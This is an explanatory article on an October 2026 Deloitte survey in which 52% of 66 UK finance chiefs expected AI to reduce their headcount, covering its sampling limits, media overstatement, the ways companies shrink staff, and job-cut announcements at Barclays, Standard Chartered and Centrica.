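# The October 2026 survey in which British finance chiefs expected AI to cut headcount

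## What the survey asked and what it found

On 14 October 2026 the accountancy and consulting firm Deloitte reported that 52% of the chief financial officers (CFOs) in its quarterly UK survey expected artificial intelligence (AI) to reduce headcount at their own companies within 12 months. Sixty-six CFOs took part, so the figure represents about 34 people, most of them at large companies. That morning the Singapore newspaper The Straits Times carried a Bloomberg report, *AI to cut headcount at more than half of British firms* (2026), which opened by describing large businesses as "ready to replace staff" with AI over the next year. This was a stronger claim than the survey result, which was about how CFOs expected staff numbers to change.

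Headcount is the number of people a company employs, and it can fall without anyone being dismissed. Redundancy, in British law, is dismissal because the employer needs fewer people to do a kind of work, or is closing. Attrition is staff resigning or retiring, which also reduces headcount if the company does not replace them. If 800 people leave a company of 10,000 in a year and it hires 500, it ends the year 300 smaller, and its CFO could have forecast that fall without planning any redundancies. The 52% figure does not distinguish such cases from companies that intend to dismiss people. It also does not show how large the expected cuts are, because a CFO who expects ten fewer posts counts the same as one who expects to lose a tenth of the workforce.

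### Why ask a finance chief

A CFO runs a company's finances, including its staff budget. A manager who plans to run a department with fewer people next year has to put that plan in the budget, so the CFO tends to learn of such plans across the company before outsiders can see the results. This makes CFOs a good source on what their companies plan to spend on staff, but a weaker one on whether a particular AI tool can do a particular clerk's work.

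CFOs have also taken on more of the decisions about AI. Deloitte's guidance for American finance chiefs describes a leadership model in which the chief information officer integrates the technology, the chief strategy officer fits it to the company's priorities, and the CFO makes sure that the investment earns a measurable return. Constellation Research's *CFOs taking on more AI oversight, says Deloitte* reports that 48% of the 1,434 finance leaders in a separate survey oversee AI, technology spending and cost controls. Deloitte's *CFOs Face Pressure to Deploy AI Quickly* (2026) reports that 19% of CFOs in its American survey, which is separate from the UK one, said they had the greatest responsibility for governing AI at their companies. The typical CFO therefore takes part in AI decisions and has a professional interest in whether they earn a return, but somebody else usually leads on them.

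### The survey and the people who answered it

Deloitte has run the UK survey every quarter since 2007. Deloitte (2026) describes it as a gauge of sentiment and balance-sheet strategy among the UK's largest businesses. Deloitte numbers the edition for the third quarter of 2026 as the 77th.

The survey began with a focus on money, not jobs or technology. Deloitte (2023) described it as the only business survey to cover big corporate users of capital and their attitudes to valuations, risk and financing. Much of the survey repeats each quarter. CFOs say how uncertain the outside world looks, how much risk they are willing to take, and what they are doing with costs, cash and debt. They also score external threats from 0 to 100. In July 2026, geopolitics came top with an average of 68, down from 79 the quarter before (Deloitte, 2026).

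The survey has regularly covered hiring for years. Deloitte (2014) reported that CFOs' expectations for hiring had risen strongly, along with those for capital and discretionary spending. In the first quarter of 2026, CFOs' hiring expectations weakened, and their top priorities were cost control and building up cash, according to Deloitte's *UK finance leaders confidence drops as geopolitical risk dominates* (2026). Ian Stewart of Deloitte said at the time that UK CFOs had rarely been more focused on cost control in 16 years. The CFOs who answered the headcount question that autumn belonged to a group that had been looking for savings for some time, regardless of AI.

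Deloitte collected the third-quarter answers between 17 September and 1 October 2026. Of the 66 CFOs, 12 worked for companies in the FTSE 100, the index of the hundred largest companies on the London Stock Exchange, and 25 for companies in the FTSE 250, which covers the next 250. The other 29 worked elsewhere. In earlier editions, this group came from smaller listed companies, large private companies and the UK subsidiaries of companies listed overseas, so these 29 also mostly represent big businesses.

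The panel used to be much larger. Deloitte's 24th survey, in the second quarter of 2013, had answers from 135 CFOs, whose companies made up 32% of the value of the quoted UK equity market. In the third quarter of 2023, 70 CFOs answered, and the 43 of their companies that were listed made up about 14% of that market.

| Edition | CFOs taking part | From FTSE 100 companies | From FTSE 250 companies |
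|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2013 | 135 | 37 | – |
| Q2 2014 | 112 | 31 | 37 |
| Q3 2023 | 70 | 13 | 26 |
| Q3 2025 | 68 | 11 | 24 |
| Q3 2026 | 66 | 12 | 25 |

Most of the shrinkage in the sample happened before 2023. Much of it came from a fall in the number of FTSE 100 companies taking part, which in 2026 was about a third of what it had been in 2013. Since 2023 the third-quarter editions have had samples of similar size and make-up, so they are at least comparable with each other. The next section discusses the sampling error in a group this small.

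### Margins and progress

Far fewer CFOs expected AI to raise profitability than to lower headcount. A third of the CFOs, about 22 people, believed that AI would help to increase operating margins in the next year, The Straits Times reported. Operating margin is operating profit as a percentage of revenue, so a company that takes in £100 million and keeps £10 million after running costs has a margin of 10%.

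Of the finance chiefs surveyed, 52% expected AI to lower headcount, but only about 33% expected it to raise margins. So at least about 19%, or about a dozen people, expected AI to shrink their staff without expecting it to improve their margins. This minimum assumes that everyone who expected higher margins also expected lower headcount. Some probably didn't, which would make the share larger.

The margin question was about AI's contribution, so a CFO could expect AI to help and still expect the overall margin to fall. Many had reason to be pessimistic about overall margins. Deloitte's *Rising costs weigh on business sentiment* records that a year earlier, in the third quarter of 2025, most CFOs expected operating margins to decline over the following 12 months. Employers had just absorbed a 6.7% rise in the National Living Wage and higher national insurance contributions, and output per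 hour worked was lower than a year before.

Deloitte also asked how far the companies had got towards the change that they ultimately expected from AI. Two-thirds of the CFOs, 67%, put themselves a quarter of the way there. Another 18% reported no progress, 13% had got halfway and 3% three-quarters of the way. Nobody had finished. (The shares add up to 101 because of rounding.)

Each CFO judged progress against their own expectations for AI, so the answers are hard to compare between companies. A bank that expects AI to rebuild most of its back office and a builder that expects a little help with invoices can both be a quarter of the way along, having done very different amounts. Comparisons over time are also difficult, because a CFO who becomes more ambitious about AI will report less progress than before, even if the company has done more in the meantime.

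The question avoids confusing the purchase of AI with a change in how people work. Surveys define and measure AI adoption, a company's use of any AI technology, in different ways, and under a loose definition a company adopts AI on the day it buys some software licences. In the week of Deloitte's release, the London training company Multiverse published a report saying that firms were spending more on AI tools without training their workers to use them. Multiverse sells such training, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the finding is consistent with the survey, in which 85% of the large companies had got no further than a quarter of the way.

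Only about 16% of the CFOs were more than a quarter of the way through their AI plans. Even if all of them expected cuts, more than a third of all respondents were forecasting lower headcount before passing that point. This may mean that the larger reductions are yet to come, since most of the expected change lies ahead. But it also means that many of the forecasts rested on little experience of how AI had affected staffing at the company, which matters at least as much for a prediction about the next 12 months.

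### How the AI questions developed

The survey took up AI gradually, starting with its effect on productivity. By the autumn of 2023, Deloitte was reporting that finance leaders believed AI would raise productivity. In 2024 it asked CFOs whether they had become more optimistic over the past 12 months that AI would improve their own organisation's performance, a question it has since repeated, though not every quarter.

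In the third quarter of 2024, 39% said that they had. The next reading, from December 2025, was 59%, according to Deloitte's *UK CFOs upbeat on tech investment and potential for AI* (2026), with 55 CFOs taking part. The figure for the second quarter of 2026 was 73%, based on answers that Deloitte (2026) collected from 58 CFOs between 1 and 13 July, about ten weeks before the fieldwork on headcount began.

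The 59% is the share of CFOs who were more optimistic than a year earlier that AI would improve their company's performance. Bloomberg's *British CFOs More Optimistic That AI Will Boost Their Firms* (2026) had this right in its headline, but its text described the figure as the share who expected AI to improve performance. A CFO who thought AI useless in 2024 and merely doubtful in 2025 has become more optimistic, while one who was enthusiastic all along has not and falls outside the 59%. The three readings show that opinion was improving at a growing share of the companies that answered, each time compared with a year earlier.

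Other figures better measure how many CFOs expected gains from AI. In December 2025, 77% expected AI to increase productivity and business performance over the next five years. In July 2026 the share was almost unchanged at 78%, while the optimism figure rose by 14 points. Deloitte's July survey also found that 50% expected productivity gains within 12 months.

That 50% is very close to the 52% who in the following quarter expected lower headcount within 12 months. But the two figures come from different rounds of answers, and the similarity may be a coincidence. They don't show that the companies getting more out of each worker are the same ones that expect to need fewer. A company whose productivity rises can keep all its workers if it sells more, and a company can cut headcount without raising output per worker.

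It is unclear whether Deloitte had asked CFOs the headcount question before the third quarter of 2026. The Bloomberg report gives no earlier figure for it, although Bloomberg's January story centred on the rise from 39% to 59%. The closest known earlier question, from July 2026, was about graduate hiring. Deloitte listed several influences on it, and CFOs said whether they expected each one to increase or reduce graduate hiring in their own business over the next 12 months. Deloitte's *Growing AI optimism among CFOs* reports that the general drive to control costs ranked as the biggest drag, followed by AI and then outsourcing.

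Graduate intake is only a small part of a large company's headcount, so that ranking cannot be treated as an earlier measure of the 52%. On outsourcing, 37% of CFOs expected less graduate hiring and 4% expected more, so well over half chose neither. If the headcount question worked the same way, the 48% outside the headline figure would also include a mixture of CFOs who expected no effect from AI, some who did not know, and perhaps a few who expected AI to increase headcount.

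In July, when the CFOs could compare AI with other pressures on recruitment, they ranked ordinary cost control above it. The autumn headline finding is about AI alone. A CFO who has been told to save money, and who expects to leave posts empty and use new software to cover the work, could reasonably count that as AI reducing headcount, even though the order to save came first.

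## How far 66 answers can speak for British firms

Deloitte surveys a panel of finance chiefs, which CFOs can join by contacting the firm. One quarterly report ended with a phone number and email address for anyone who wanted to take part (Deloitte, 2024). Deloitte reported that 64 CFOs had answered that quarter but not how many it had asked, so outsiders can't calculate a response rate. Its notes on the early 2026 editions follow the same pattern. Deloitte describes the respondents there as finance chiefs of "major companies in the UK", without giving a minimum turnover or staff number for a major company.

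A pollster who ends up with too few young people in a sample will usually count each of them a little more. Deloitte's notes mention no such weighting for companies, so a CFO with 2,000 staff presumably counts the same as one with 200,000. (The "weighted averages" in the survey are something else: Deloitte uses them to turn CFOs' ratings of a risk into a score out of 100.)

The 66 respondents in autumn 2026 included the CFOs of 37 of the 350 companies in the FTSE 100 and FTSE 250, about a tenth. The CFOs of the other 313 either weren't invited or didn't reply.

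The respondents also change from quarter to quarter. Fifty-five CFOs took part in December 2025, 79 in March 2026 and 58 in July. In early 2024 the respondents included 37 listed companies, together worth £201 billion, or about 8% of the UK stock market. In December 2025 they included 31, but Deloitte put their value at £389 billion, about 14% of the market. The addition of one or two of the largest companies on the exchange can account for a jump like that. A change in results between two editions may therefore reflect who answered as well as what CFOs think.

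### A plain share or a net balance

Deloitte presents many of its results as net balances, which are the percentage of respondents expecting a rise minus the percentage expecting a fall. Suppose 52% of CFOs expect headcount to fall, 5% expect it to rise and the rest expect no change. The net balance is 5 − 52 = −47. It would also be −47 if 47% expected a fall and nobody expected a rise, or if 70% expected a fall and 23% expected a rise. Readers therefore can't tell from the net balance alone how many respondents gave either answer.

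Deloitte sometimes reverses the sign of a net figure to make it easier to read. In its July 2026 question on graduate hiring, 37% of CFOs expected outsourcing to reduce their intake and 4% expected an increase, which Deloitte reported as a net 33% expecting a reduction. On the same question, a net 47% expected AI to reduce their intake. The five-point gap between that figure and the autumn's 52% isn't evidence of a rise, because the 47% covers only graduates.

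The 52% is probably a plain share of respondents rather than a net balance. According to the notes in Deloitte's *UK finance leaders’ confidence drops as geopolitical risk dominates agenda* (2026), the firm labels a percentage "net" wherever it uses a net balance. The Straits Times gave the 52% without that label, but this is weak evidence because journalists sometimes drop the word. In October 2025, for example, the financial news site investingLive (2025) reported that 84% of CFOs foresaw higher operating costs, when Deloitte's figure was a net 84%.

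More than half of the respondents expected lower headcount, whether the 52% is a plain share or a net balance. If it is a net balance, the share of CFOs expecting a fall would be at least 52%, and could be as high as 76% if the other 24% expected a rise. The calculations below use the plain share because it is the more cautious reading.

### The margin of error

If all 66 CFOs answered the question, 34 of them (51.5%, which rounds to 52%) forecast a fall and 32 did not. If one of the 34 had answered differently, the split would have been 33 to 33, and newspapers could not have accurately written "more than half".

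Even a perfectly random sample of 66 would leave a wide range of possible values for all large companies. Statisticians express that range as a confidence interval, and for a percentage from a small sample they often use a formula that the American statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share in the sample, n is the number of respondents, and z is 1.96 for the usual 95% confidence level. With p = 34/66 and n = 66, the interval is 51.4% plus or minus 11.7 points, or about 40% to 63%. If the sample were random, this result would be compatible with anything from two in five companies expecting AI to cut headcount to a clear majority.

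For the lower limit of the interval to exceed 50%, at least 41 of the 66 CFOs would have had to expect cuts, or the survey would have needed about 2,400 respondents with exactly 52% expecting them. The formula is for an infinite population, but the number of big companies is limited. If the population were only the 350 companies in the two indices, the interval would be about a tenth narrower but would still include 50%.

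CFOs chose to join the panel and then chose to reply. No interval calculated from 66 answers allows for that, because the calculation assumes that chance alone decided which companies answered. For example, 420 of 1,000 large companies might expect AI to cut their headcount. If 15% of the CFOs at those companies reply, and 10% of the CFOs at the others, the survey hears from 63 CFOs who expect cuts and 58 who don't. The published figure would be 52%, although the true one is 42%.

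The response rates could also be reversed, with CFOs who expect cuts less willing to reply. If 620 of the 1,000 companies expect cuts, the survey then gets 62 replies forecasting cuts and 57 others. The published figure is again 52%, although the true one is 62%. A fairly small difference in willingness to answer can therefore move the result by ten points in either direction, before any sampling error. Asking ten times as many companies would reduce the sampling error but not this bias.

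It is hard to guess which way such a bias would run. CFOs who are reorganising their companies around AI may be keener to talk to a consulting firm, but those preparing redundancies have good reason to say nothing. Most of the questionnaire is about risk, costs and financing, so few CFOs can have joined the panel to give their views on AI and jobs. That makes a large bias less likely.

### The other 5.5 million businesses

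The Department for Business and Trade's annual Business Population Estimates put the number of British private-sector businesses at about 5.5 million at the start of 2024. About three-quarters of them employed nobody apart from their owners. These businesses have no staff to cut, so most British firms could not reduce headcount because of AI, even if every employer planned to.

Businesses with fewer than 50 employees made up 99% of businesses and provided just under half of private-sector employment. Medium-sized businesses, with 50 to 249 employees, provided about an eighth. A little over 8,000 businesses had 250 employees or more, and these provided about 40%. Deloitte's 66 respondents come from less than 1% of these large businesses, mostly the biggest ones. A care-home chain with 400 staff is a large business in the official statistics, but it has little in common with a FTSE 100 bank.

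Surveying big companies still makes sense because each one employs so many people. Large businesses make up about 0.15% of all firms in the official count but average more than 1,300 workers each. A company of 20,000 that shrinks by 5% loses 1,000 posts, as many as 200 companies of 50 people that lose five each. Someone studying jobs can therefore learn more from a few hundred well-chosen companies than from many thousands of corner shops, and a panel of large-company CFOs is a sensible place to start.

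But the 52% is a share of CFOs, and it could be very different from the share of jobs. If the 34 companies expecting cuts employed 2,000 people each and the other 32 employed 20,000 each, only about 10% of the staff at the surveyed companies would work for an employer that expects AI to lower headcount. If the two sizes were swapped, the share would be 91%. Because large employers are important, there is reason to want a figure weighted by staff numbers, but the 52% isn't weighted that way.

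Many of the jobs may not be in Britain, either. Large mining, drinks and pharmaceutical companies on the London Stock Exchange have much of their workforce abroad, so a CFO who forecasts lower headcount for the whole company may be thinking of a service centre in India or Poland. The panel also includes UK subsidiaries of foreign companies, and an overseas head office may decide how many people they employ.

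### What a forecast of lower headcount covers

The question's one clear strength is that it was about the CFOs' own companies, so they could use their budgets to estimate staff numbers. Some of Deloitte's regular questions are about UK companies in general, which means CFOs have to guess about other people's businesses. In March 2026, for example, a net 79% of respondents expected UK companies to reduce hiring.

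The survey result doesn't show how large any cut would be, how firms would make it, or how sure the CFOs were. A CFO who thinks a fall in headcount is slightly more likely than not gives the same answer as one who has already approved the cuts.

Readers can't easily tell from a percentage like this whether each CFO was comparing future headcount with today's level or with what it would be without AI. A company of 10,000 people might need 10,400 next year to keep up with demand, but only 10,100 if it uses AI. Its headcount would be 300 lower than without AI, but 100 higher than today. Some CFOs would count this as AI reducing headcount and some would not.

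A shrinking company has the reverse problem. If losing customers would have cut its staff from 10,000 to 9,500, and AI brings the total down to 9,400, its CFO can truthfully forecast that AI will reduce headcount. But anyone who later sees 600 fewer staff may attribute the whole drop to AI, even though AI caused only 100 of the losses.

### From finding to headline

The claim spread quickly and grew stronger as news sites repeated it. The Straits Times published Bloomberg's story at 8.20 a.m. Singapore time on 14 October. Four minutes later, the technology news site IT之家 published a Chinese version titled *德勤调查：英国过半大企业未来一年打算用AI替代打工人* (2026). The title means "Deloitte survey: more than half of large British companies plan to replace workers with AI in the next year". Between them, the two pages described the same 52% in several ways.

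| Where | Wording |
|---|---|
| The Straits Times, headline | AI to cut headcount at "more than half of British firms" |
| The Straits Times, first sentence | Many large businesses are "ready to replace staff" with AI |
| The Straits Times, photo caption | 52% of CFOs "expect to cut headcount due to the technology" |
| The Straits Times, AI-generated summary | 52% of UK CFOs "expect AI to cut headcount" |
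| IT之家, headline | More than half of large British companies plan to replace workers with AI |
| IT之家, article | 52% of CFOs expect to use AI to lay off staff |

The most careful wording in the table, which an AI wrote, is that CFOs expect AI to cut headcount. That is a forecast, which a CFO can make without having decided anything. The photo caption's "expect to cut" is closer to a plan. "Ready to replace staff" goes further, since it implies that the company has finished preparing and that software will take over particular people's work. According to the same story, two-thirds of the CFOs had got only a quarter of the way towards the change they expected from AI. Bloomberg's reporters also wrote that AI and high employment costs were encouraging firms to "expand with fewer roles", which a company can do just by hiring less.

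The Chinese article completed the change from lower headcount to layoffs. Its headline kept the word "large", which the English one had dropped. The Straits Times also gave the story a shorter title for browser tabs and social media, "AI to cut headcount at more than half of firms", which left out "British" and the CFOs as well as "large".

Journalists can describe this survey accurately by attributing its results only to the people who answered. In July, Reuters' *UK chief financial officers turn more hopeful about AI* (2026) attributed that quarter's results to finance bosses "at many of Britain's biggest companies". An accurate description of the autumn result would be that just over half of 66 finance chiefs, mostly at large companies, expected AI to reduce their staff numbers within a year.

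Some of the overstatement came from Deloitte itself, so a reporter could misstate the results by copying its press office. Deloitte's January 2026 press release opened by describing the 59% of finance chiefs who had become more optimistic about AI as 59% of "the UK's largest businesses", based on 55 replies. In July, Deloitte summarised its 73% as the share of CFOs who were optimistic that AI would materially improve performance, leaving out the comparison with a year earlier.

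### Deloitte's interest in the answer

Deloitte sells advice on AI. Its American firm lists AI and engineering among its consulting services, and that firm's *Finance Workforce Strategy in the AI Era* offers CFOs guidance on skills gaps and preparing their teams. The American and British firms are legally separate, but they share a brand, and both have a reason to want companies to take AI seriously. Most finance chiefs in the survey expect AI to change their staffing, with most of that change still to come, which is good publicity for a firm that helps companies make such changes.

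Deloitte's commentary sometimes leans that way. In July, Deloitte wrote that many companies were "now well into their AI deployment programmes". Three months later, 67% of its respondents said they were only a quarter of the way to the change they expected.

The numbers show less sign of it. Deloitte has published bad news about business confidence for years, including a net balance of −57% in March 2026, the lowest in six years. The autumn survey also found that only a third of CFOs expected AI to help margins within a year, which a firm that wanted to promote AI projects would be unlikely to invent. Deloitte provides its historical data series in a PDF and, on request, a spreadsheet, and four financial data services carry them. With nearly two decades of results in circulation, it would be difficult to adjust one of the regular questions without anyone noticing.

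The headcount question doesn't have that protection, because no earlier results for it are known. Each quarter, Deloitte adds special questions to its regular ones, such as one in early 2024 about how geopolitical events could damage companies. A commercial interest could influence which questions it chooses, or which result it puts first in a press release, without anyone altering an answer. The published series don't help with this, because they only give percentages for the whole panel. Outsiders can follow a trend, but they can't recount the 66 answers by company size or separate British jobs from foreign ones.

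## How AI lowers a company's headcount

Most jobs consist of several tasks, and AI usually takes over or speeds up only some of them. An insurance claims handler reads documents, phones customers, decides what to pay and writes letters. A language model can draft the letters in seconds, but the insurer may still want a person to phone a family whose house has burned down. A job's AI exposure is the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up. A highly exposed job won't necessarily disappear, because somebody has to do the remaining tasks, and the employer may never set up AI to do the others.

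A hypothetical insurer has 10,000 staff, a third of whom handle claims. The claims handlers spend 40% of their week on letters and summaries, and AI halves that time, which frees 20% of their hours. Checking the AI's drafts uses up a quarter of the time saved, leaving 15%. Across the whole company, that comes to 5% of working hours.

Nobody has lost a job at this point. Each person on a team of 20 handlers has about five spare hours a week. Together, those hours add up to three people's work, but the manager can only remove three posts by rearranging the caseload so that the other 17 cover it all. On a team of four, the saving is about half a person, and everyone will probably just finish work on time. AI can therefore reduce staff numbers more easily in a call centre or a big back office, where hundreds of people do similar work, than in a small specialist team.

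Managers can also find other uses for the hours. The handlers could settle more claims, which helps if the insurer is growing or has a backlog. Or they could handle the same claims better by calling customers back sooner and catching more fraud.

Whether the company ends up with fewer people depends largely on demand. Headcount is output divided by output per worker, so its percentage change is

(1 + growth in output) / (1 + growth in output per worker) − 1

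Headcount falls only if output per worker grows faster than demand for the company's output. At the insurer, the same work now takes 95% of the hours, so each worker can produce about 5.3% more. If business grows by 2%, the insurer needs 3.1% fewer people, a fall of about 310. With the same AI but 6% more business, it needs about 70 more people than before.

AI could create some of that demand by making the product cheaper. If wages are half of the insurer's costs, using 5% less labour lowers its costs by 2.5%. But even if it passes the whole saving on to customers, sales have to rise by 5.3% to keep everyone busy, more than twice the percentage fall in price. Its rivals can probably buy the same software and cut their prices too.

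### Leaving posts empty

Attrition alone could lower the insurer's headcount by about 300 in a year. If 10% of its staff leave each year and managers replace seven in ten of them, headcount falls by 3% in the first year, to 9,700. After five years at that rate, it is down by 14%.

How fast headcount falls depends on how many people leave and how many of them the company replaces. The table shows the fall over one year.

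| Staff leaving each year | Seven in ten replaced | Half replaced | None replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 10% | 3% | 5% | 10% |
| 20% | 6% | 10% | 20% |

A company that few people leave can't shrink quickly through attrition, even with a complete hiring freeze. People also tend to stay when other jobs are scarce, so attrition slows in a weak economy, when many companies most want to save money.

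Cutting jobs through attrition saves the company redundancy pay and some recruitment spending, but the company doesn't choose who leaves. At an insurer, for example, AI may have freed up claims handlers' time while the people resigning are actuaries. The insurer then has to replace the actuaries or train other staff to do their work. Jobs cut through attrition don't appear in redundancy statistics. Outsiders see only fewer job advertisements and a lower staff number in the next annual report.

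Customer service managers seem to favour attrition over layoffs. The research firm Gartner (2026) reported in April that 63% of the service leaders in its survey were reducing frontline headcount gradually through attrition. Only 31% had made AI-driven layoffs or planned to make them by the end of March 2027. These aren't British figures, but call centres work in much the same way everywhere. The managers relying on attrition were also moving some of their remaining staff to more valuable work, so a department can use the hours AI frees both to cut staff and to improve service.

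### Hiring fewer graduates and juniors

A large employer typically sets its graduate intake once a year, well before the recruits start, so a decision this autumn affects headcount next autumn. If our insurer normally takes 200 graduates and halves the intake, it is at first only 1% smaller than it would have been, but it saves the salaries and training costs straight away.

A company that stops hiring beginners will later lack people with five years' experience, because it has not trained any. Nickle LaMoreaux, IBM's head of human resources, gave this as a reason for hiring more beginners, warning that without them "the well simply dries up". Quartz (2026) reports that IBM planned to triple its entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026.

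Redundancy statistics don't count graduates whom nobody hired. Youth unemployment figures may include these graduates, but they also include young people who are out of work for other reasons.

The best British evidence on this route is Deloitte's July 2026 survey, in which AI ranked second to cost control as a reason for hiring fewer graduates. A net 64% of CFOs expected cost control to reduce their graduate intake over the next 12 months, compared with a net 47% for AI. Cost control had also been the main reason for reduced intake over the previous 12 months, at a net 62%, so the CFOs expected little change in its effect.

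At least 11% of the CFOs must have expected both cost control and AI to reduce their intake, since 64% and 47% add up to 111%. The overlap is probably much larger, because a company with a savings target has good reason to look for software that does junior work.

In November 2026 the British standards body BSI published a larger survey, of 1,287 business leaders. Martins (2026), in *Businesses cutting jobs for AI risk undermining future talent*, reports that 54% of them said AI was helping to reduce headcount, up from 41% the year before, and 49% said it had already reduced entry-level opportunities. These figures cover nine countries, not just Britain, and "helping to reduce headcount" could mean anything from leaving a vacancy unfilled to mass dismissals. Half saw AI as a tool for cutting costs, while 65% said they invested in it mainly to improve productivity and efficiency.

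Kate Field of BSI described a race among businesses to show "just how AI-enabled they are". Leaders who want to show this may credit AI with savings they would have made anyway, so there is reason to treat the 54% with some caution.

Marco Amitrano, the chief executive of PwC UK, disagrees that AI is holding back junior recruitment. PwC is one of Deloitte's main rivals and a big recruiter of graduates. In October 2026 he said he expected graduate hiring across professional services to "push back up again" (Harris-Davison, 2026, *PwC chief*). He blamed the flat hiring of the past year or two on economic instability and low investment.

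PwC's hiring figures give him modest support. The firm took on about 1,300 entry-level recruits in 2026, which it called "broadly consistent" with the year before. Steady hiring is a good sign at a firm whose juniors do a lot of the paperwork AI can speed up, but it isn't a recovery, and PwC had not yet decided how many to hire the following year. The firm also needs graduates to keep applying, so its chief executive was unlikely to tell them that software would take their jobs.

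Amitrano and the CFOs both mainly blame financial pressure, but they differ over what happens next. If Amitrano is right, graduate intakes should recover when the economy does, however good the software is by then. But if AI has replaced some of the work that juniors used to do, a company could return to growth and still keep its intake small.

### Ending contracts with outside workers

Companies also buy in a lot of labour, such as freelance programmers, agency staff and call centres run by suppliers. When AI can do some of this work, the company can let a contract lapse or renew it for less. This may take only weeks with agency workers. Outsourcing deals often run for years and include fees for leaving early, so a manager will usually wait for the renewal date. The company doesn't normally owe redundancy pay to a supplier's staff.

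A company's headcount generally excludes outside workers, so a CFO could replace hundreds of them with software and truthfully tell Deloitte that AI had not reduced headcount. Cutting outside work can even protect employees' jobs, for example when a programming team that has become faster with AI takes back work from a contractor. The contractor may then have to make its own staff redundant. Those redundancies count as the contractor's, and if its offices are abroad, they don't appear in British statistics.

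Outsourcing can also make AI's effect on headcount look larger than it is. A company that outsources its IT support has fewer employees, though just as many people may be doing the work. If it introduces an AI assistant in the same month, an outsider could easily attribute the whole fall to AI.

### Making people redundant

Redundancy lets a company choose which posts go and when. It suits an employer whose AI has taken over most of one kind of work. If 10% of a department's staff leave each year and nobody is replaced, attrition takes more than six years to halve the department, while a redundancy programme can do it in months.

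Redundancies are the most expensive route at the start. The employer has to consult staff, give notice and usually pay redundancy money, so the first year's savings may be small or negative. Morale can suffer too, and the most employable staff may leave before the company decides whom to keep.

Official statistics count redundancies, including voluntary ones, where staff accept money to leave. But large employers often announce a total number of job cuts, then freeze hiring, move some people to other jobs and ask for volunteers, and dismiss people only if headcount is still too high. An announcement of 1,000 job cuts may therefore add far fewer than 1,000 people to the redundancy figures.

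### What large British employers have announced

Hunt and Grice (2026), in *Jobs apocalypse*, counted more than 130,000 job cuts from all causes at Britain's biggest businesses over two years. Outsiders mostly have to rely on executives to say which cuts involved AI. Executives may exaggerate AI's role to impress investors or play it down to calm their staff.

Barclays made the biggest announcement that autumn on 22 October 2026, eight days after Deloitte published its survey. The bank said it was reducing its headcount by about 5,000, or 5%, during the year. About 1,000 of those jobs had gone in the first half (Ingham, 2026, *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs as it rolls out AI*), so the other 4,000 or so were expected cuts. The bank gave its total as a reduction in full-time employees, which could include unfilled vacancies as well as redundancies.

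Anna Cross, Barclays' finance director, told investors that about 60% of the restructuring related to support functions, "including fewer developers as AI makes our people more productive". This links AI directly to headcount, but only for developers. Her other examples were about technology more broadly. Better customer-facing systems had reduced call-centre volumes by 10% in a year, and changes to branch staffing had reduced the number of employees per branch by about 10% (Mawson, 2026, *Barclays calls AI ‘icing on the cake’ as it culls jobs*).

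Journalists then asked the chief executive, CS Venkatakrishnan, how many of the cuts were due to AI. He didn't give a number, and news outlets reported his answer differently. *Barclays and Natwest signal start of banking’s AI job squeeze* (Norman, 2026) reports that he credited AI with the "bulk" of the efficiency gains. *Barclays Cuts 5,000 Jobs as Executives Cite AI Gains* (2026), on the blog Bot Mutiny, quotes him at greater length, from The Guardian. In that version, he credited the bank's investment in technology and its simpler processes, and added that AI had an important role and might have a more important one in future. The longer version is more believable, because he also called AI "the icing on the cake", an odd description of the source of most of the gains.

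The Euronews headline *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs as it turns to AI* (2026) is easy to read as 5,000 jobs lost to AI, but Sharon Graham, who leads the trade union Unite, accused the bank of using AI "as an excuse". There is some support for her view. Barclays also cut 5,000 jobs in 2023 (Fortune, 2024), the first full year after ChatGPT's release, so AI isn't needed to explain a second cut of the same size.

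The bank's tone changed during 2026, though. In April the head of Barclays UK, Vim Maru, compared AI to the cash machine and said that banks had redeployed staff after its introduction instead of making them redundant. In May Venkatakrishnan said that AI's "fundamental impact" was coming but that he didn't quite see it yet. By October his finance director was telling investors that AI meant fewer developers. In early November Norman reported that the remaining cuts were due by the end of the year.

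Standard Chartered, a London-based bank that does most of its business in Asia and Africa, has been more willing to attribute job cuts to AI. In May 2026 it announced that it would cut more than 15% of its corporate function roles by 2030 (Alliance News, *StanChart to axe jobs amid greater AI usage*, 2026). *StanChart targets higher return, to reduce more than 7,000 roles by 2030* (Li, 2026) bases its total on about 51,000 support staff, while MPA's *Banking giant to axe nearly 8,000 jobs in sweeping AI overhaul* puts the cuts at about 7,800, based on 52,000 staff.

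The chief executive, Bill Winters, spoke of "reductions in favour of machines" that would accelerate with AI, according to GB News' *Major British bank to slash 7,800 jobs*. He also said AI would replace "lower-value human capital", and later apologised to staff for the phrase.

Few of these jobs are likely to be in Britain. MPA names Chennai, Bengaluru, Kuala Lumpur and Warsaw as the places most affected, and says that some workers will probably move to other roles. The bank is also spreading the 15% cut over four years, or about 4% a year. A company that loses 10% of its staff annually could manage that by replacing only six of every ten people who leave.

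The bank wants income per employee to rise by about 20% by 2028, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *渣打CEO回应AI失业潮* (2026). Its income was 9% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year before, and two years of growth at that rate would raise income by 19%. Growth alone could therefore bring the bank close to its target with the same total number of staff, even while its back offices shrank.

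Winters said at a conference in Hong Kong on 3 November that automation had removed about 25,000 roles in his 11 years at the bank, and that other roles had replaced them, leaving the total unchanged at about 100,000. MPA reported a total of only 82,000 in May, so his figures may be rough. On those numbers, automation has been removing about 2,300 roles a year, while the new plan would remove about 2,000 a year. It may differ in that the bank doesn't promise to create as many jobs as it removes. 凤凰网 also reports that Hong Kong's banking regulator had asked Standard Chartered whether it was using AI as a cover for layoffs.

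Centrica, the energy company that owns British Gas, said in July 2026 that it would cut around 1,300 jobs, according to Reuters' *British Gas owner Centrica to cut 1,300 jobs* (2026). It mentioned AI tools alongside a round of job cuts for the first time, but its chief executive, Chris O'Shea, told investors that "AI isn't driving these particular job reductions". He attributed them mainly to customers' behaviour, as CXM's *British Gas Cuts 1,300 Contact Centre Jobs* reports. More than 90% of customers tried a digital channel first, and calls had fallen by 20%. Charlotte Brumpton-Childs of the GMB union said that British Gas was giving human jobs "to chatbots".

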